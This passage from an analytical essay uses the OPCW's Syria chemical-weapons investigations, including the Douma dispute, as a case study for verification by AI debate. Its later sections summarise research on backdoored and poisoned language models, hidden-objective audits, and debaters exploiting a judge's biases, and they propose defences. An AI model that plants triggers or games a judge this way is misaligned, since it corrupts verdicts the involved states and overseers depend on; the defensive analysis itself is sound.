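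Russia had voted for the joint investigation, but it objected that the investigators never went to Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and took no samples at the air base they linked to the attack. Russia vetoed three resolutions to extend their mandate in less than four weeks. The first veto came two days before they delivered their report on Khan Shaykhun.

Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto.

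| Date | Body | Proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint investigation | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining | Vetoed |
| November 16, 2017 | Security Council | Extend it | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining | Vetoed |
| November 17, 2017 | Security Council | Extend it for 30 days | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstaining | Vetoed |
| June 27, 2018 | Conference | Let the OPCW identify attackers | 82 for, 24 against | Adopted |
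| July 9, 2020 | Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to correct its declaration | 29 for, 3 against, 9 abstaining | Adopted |
| April 21, 2021 | Conference | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 for, 15 against, 34 abstaining | Adopted |

The counting rules mattered. The Council's 2020 decision passed with one vote to spare. The 2021 suspension won 85% of the votes that counted, but only 45% of the 193 members supported it. Under the Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, it would have needed 129 votes and failed. According to the Oman Observer, France proposed the suspension on behalf of 46 countries, and Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among the 15 that voted against it. The totals do not show how many governments were persuaded by the evidence and how many voted with their allies.

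### Reasonable grounds

The 2018 decision led the Secretariat to set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which had published five reports by early 2026.

| Report | Attack | Who the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Three in Ltamenah, March 2017 (sarin twice, chlorine once) | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
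| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 (mustard gas) | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 (a gas cylinder) | Syrian air force |

The report on Islamic State is some evidence that the team did not exist only to blame the Syrian government, though it does not show that the other four reports are right.

The team reaches a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds". OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) describes this standard as usual in international fact-finding. It requires less certainty than a criminal conviction, and nobody has expressed it as a percentage. A body that uses it should expect some of its findings to be wrong, so the consequences of a finding matter.

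After the Ltamenah report, the Council asked Syria to declare the sites where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this in the 90 days allowed. The Conference then suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. According to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), no member had received such a sanction before.

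The delay gave Syria a chance to avoid the penalty, which reduces the harm a mistaken finding can do. But an innocent state could not have met the first demand, because it would have had no such sites to declare. A treaty that copies the two steps should demand only what an innocent state can do, such as opening a named building to inspectors.

### The Douma case

On the evening of April 7, 2018, dozens of people died in the rebel-held town of Douma during a government offensive. OPCW inspectors first reached the site two weeks later. By then the government and Russian forces held the town, and the inspectors could not examine the bodies. They found one yellow gas cylinder on a roof terrace, above the rooms where most of the victims had died, and another on a bed in a second building. In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported that it had found no nerve agent but had reasonable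 grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

Two inspectors had disagreed, and their objections leaked in 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer, compared the damage to the cylinders and buildings with what a fall from an aircraft should have caused. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had complained in June 2018 that a draft report was misleading about the chemical evidence, partly because it left out how faint the traces of chlorine compounds were. According to leaked notes of a meeting that month, toxicologists also thought the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

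In February 2020 the OPCW published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. It said that Henderson had not belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission and had lacked much of its evidence, and that Whelan had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. Its Director-General had earlier explained that Henderson's paper suggested who was responsible, a question outside the mission's mandate. These are fair points, but they do not identify an error in Henderson's calculation.

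The Investigation and Identification Team gave a fuller answer in January 2023, based on 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and computer simulations of the cylinders' fall and the spread of the gas. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team also examined and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene.

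Russia and Syria rejected the report. They said that rebels and the White Helmets, a rescue group in rebel areas, had staged the attack. In April 2018 they had brought residents and medical workers to The Hague to deny that the attack had happened. They also argued that the Conference had no right to create the team, and that the team relied on evidence from the government's enemies.

The complaint about evidence had some merit, but Syria had largely caused the problem by refusing to work with the team. In 2021 it also told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed both cylinders. They were at a different site when the strike occurred, although the Secretariat had told Syria not to move them.

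Overall, the evidence favors the 2023 finding. In January 2025, after the government fell, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to give investigators false testimony. They may have wanted to distance themselves from a defeated government, but their account makes the earlier denials much weaker evidence.

The OPCW still handled the disagreement badly. A dissenting inspector could write to his superiors or leak, and a doubtful member state could compare the arguments only through leaked papers and official replies. AI debate would have suited this disagreement. One debater could have argued that a helicopter dropped the cylinders and the other that the scene was staged, and they might have narrowed the dispute to how fast a cylinder must fall to break a particular roof. The judge could have examined Henderson's assumptions about height and reinforcement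 one at a time. But if the two sides' simulations had differed in dozens of small assumptions, the debate could have ended in an obfuscated argument.

### What inspectors found after December 2024

The new government, under President Ahmed al-Sharaa, opened sites and archives that its predecessor had closed, and inspectors began visiting them in March 2025. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* referred to evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at one undeclared site. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions at several other sites, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013.

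Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, told the Conference in November 2026 that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found aerial bombs in August. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using such weapons.

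These discoveries allow a rare check on an international body's earlier conclusions.

| Earlier position | Evidence since December 2024 | Where this leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat could not accept Syria's declaration as complete | Undeclared munitions, chemicals and sites, which Syria added to its declaration in June 2026 | Confirmed |
| The Council inferred in 2020 that Syria still had undeclared weapons | Dozens of aerial bombs and rockets | Confirmed, though nobody knows the total |
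| The old government declared 26 locations | The Secretariat has information on over 100 more that may have been involved | Contradicted, but inspectors had visited only about 20 places by May 2026 |
| The Secretariat raised 26 issues about the declaration | It had resolved 7 by late June 2026 | Mostly open |
| The Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for specific attacks | Medical workers withdrew their denials about Douma | Somewhat stronger for Douma, but flight records could test it further |

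The discoveries don't contradict the OPCW's earlier reports, which covered only what Syria had chosen to declare. The OPCW had truthfully reported the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014.

The hidden bombs do not show who attacked a particular town, so they do not settle the attribution cases. Syria's archives may hold better evidence. Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by October 2026 (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). The Secretariat has also asked Syria for logs, daily reports and flight records from military sites for its continuing investigations. The Kafr Zeita case was the first attribution investigation in which Syria cooperated (France, 2026), and the team again concluded that a helicopter had dropped a yellow cylinder. That fits the account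 of Douma but supports it only weakly, because the same team reached both conclusions.

Syria's new leaders fought the old government and have an interest in exposing it. The munitions are more convincing than the leaders' statements because OPCW staff examined the munitions. Some doubts remain. 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly. New evidence seems unlikely to persuade a state that rejects the organization collecting it.

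### The penalty and the finding

Under a 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing all three of the Council's demands. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and said that this did not set a precedent. The Council restored them by consensus in July 2026, although in late June the Secretariat still had 19 unresolved issues about Syria's declaration. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that the Council's decision neither accepted the declaration as complete nor affected anyone's criminal responsibility.

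The members were probably right to reward a government that had opened its sites. But the next state to lose its rights will surely cite the case, whatever the Conference wrote about precedent. A treaty that uses AI debate should also let the parties relax a penalty when circumstances change, but the finding should stay on the record unless new evidence overturns it.

The investigators' findings did not bring the old government into compliance. It ignored the Council's demands for four years and then lost power in a civil war. But by then the Secretariat had spent a decade recording gaps in Syria's declaration, and it had an agreed mandate to pursue them when the new government let it in.

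### What joint inspection of an AI judge could show

Russia approved the joint investigation in 2015, renewed it in 2016 and ended it in 2017. A state that had inspected an AI judge and found it fair could change its mind just as easily after losing. The inspection would still be worthwhile, because other governments would be less likely to believe a vague complaint from a state that had approved the judge.

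Two states could check several things:

- They can confirm that the judge in the hearing is the one they inspected, by comparing a short code calculated from the whole model file. Any change to the file changes the code.
- They can look for favoritism by giving the judge the same case twice, with the countries' names exchanged.
- They can measure its accuracy on invented disputes with known answers. Real cases such as Krasnoyarsk would be a poor test because the model has probably read how they ended.
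- They can examine its training data and internal workings for signs of a hidden aim.

Access to a model's training data and internals can make a large difference to an audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The states should therefore insist on full access, though the study tested one planted aim and the auditors knew there was something to find.

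Tests of behavior have a more basic limit. If 3,000 test disputes produce no unfair verdict, a state can be 95% confident that the judge is unfair in less than 0.1% of similar disputes chosen at random. But a debater can search for the rare wording that makes the judge fail and use it.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a word, phrase or pattern that changes a model's normal behavior. A judge with a trigger could be accurate in every test and still rule for one state whenever that state's debater used a certain phrase.

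*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated the danger. The researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained models on examples that provoked the bad behavior, some learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

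Testing cannot cover every possible trigger, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences. Access to the model does not guarantee finding a backdoor either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues used methods from cryptography to plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing could find. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector who could read every number in the model could not find it. They did not prove this for modern language models, but their result shows that inspectors can find nothing wrong with a rigged judge.

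A state might be able to bias the judge without access to its developer. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce nonsense in response to a trigger. Biasing a legal judgment would be harder, but a government could publish far more than 250 documents on the internet and wait for developers to collect them. The two states could reduce this risk by training the judge on an agreed set of older texts, though it would probably know less as a result.

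### Debaters that exploit the judge

A judge can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Carro and colleagues use "judge hacking" to mean advanced AI systems learning to exploit a judge's biases and prior beliefs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges often accepted an answer as correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". A better judge would not fall for that trick, but a debater trained against that judge could find others.

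Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026 that make this a practical concern. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Voudouris and colleagues showed that if a judge makes systematic errors, a dishonest debater may be able to win by steering the debate toward them. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, favored long objections. The 2018 theorem assumes a judge without such errors.

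Voudouris and colleagues suggest a jury of different judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, using panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, even as the panels grew. The mix of judges seems to have mattered more, since minority judges tended to give up correct answers in panels of identical models, but this tendency reversed in mixed panels.

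Some weaknesses are easy to fix. Earlier work had found that speaking second could be an advantage, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and also showed the judge the arguments in the opposite order.

If both states can practice against the judge they have inspected, the one with more computing power can practice more. The two states could instead approve a pool of, say, ten judges from different developers and draw one at random after the debaters submit their final statements. A trick that works on only one judge would then have a one in ten chance of working. The draw would not protect against weaknesses that all ten judges share, and a debater might concentrate on those.

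### Answering a losing state

Human judges would not remove the problem of manipulation. In April 2018, while the OPCW was working on the Douma and Salisbury cases, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network from a nearby car park. Russia denied wrongdoing. A government willing to try this could also steal an AI judge, replace it or read the debate in progress, so the computer running the judge needs both good software and guards from both sides.

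The procedure also needs a way to answer a state that claims the judge was rigged. The OPCW had to defend its own investigators, which convinced few of their opponents. A losing state could instead be entitled to a standard retest. A program that both states approved in advance would reword the debaters' statements 200 times without changing their meaning, and the judge would decide each version afresh. This would disrupt most triggers planted in the judge that depend on an exact phrase, but not one that depends on the content of an argument.

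The verdict would stand if it stayed the same in at least 190 of the 200 versions. If it stayed the same in only 110, the judge would be close to guessing, and the finding should change to "not yet shown". The losing state should not write the new versions, because with enough attempts it could probably find a wording that reversed any verdict.
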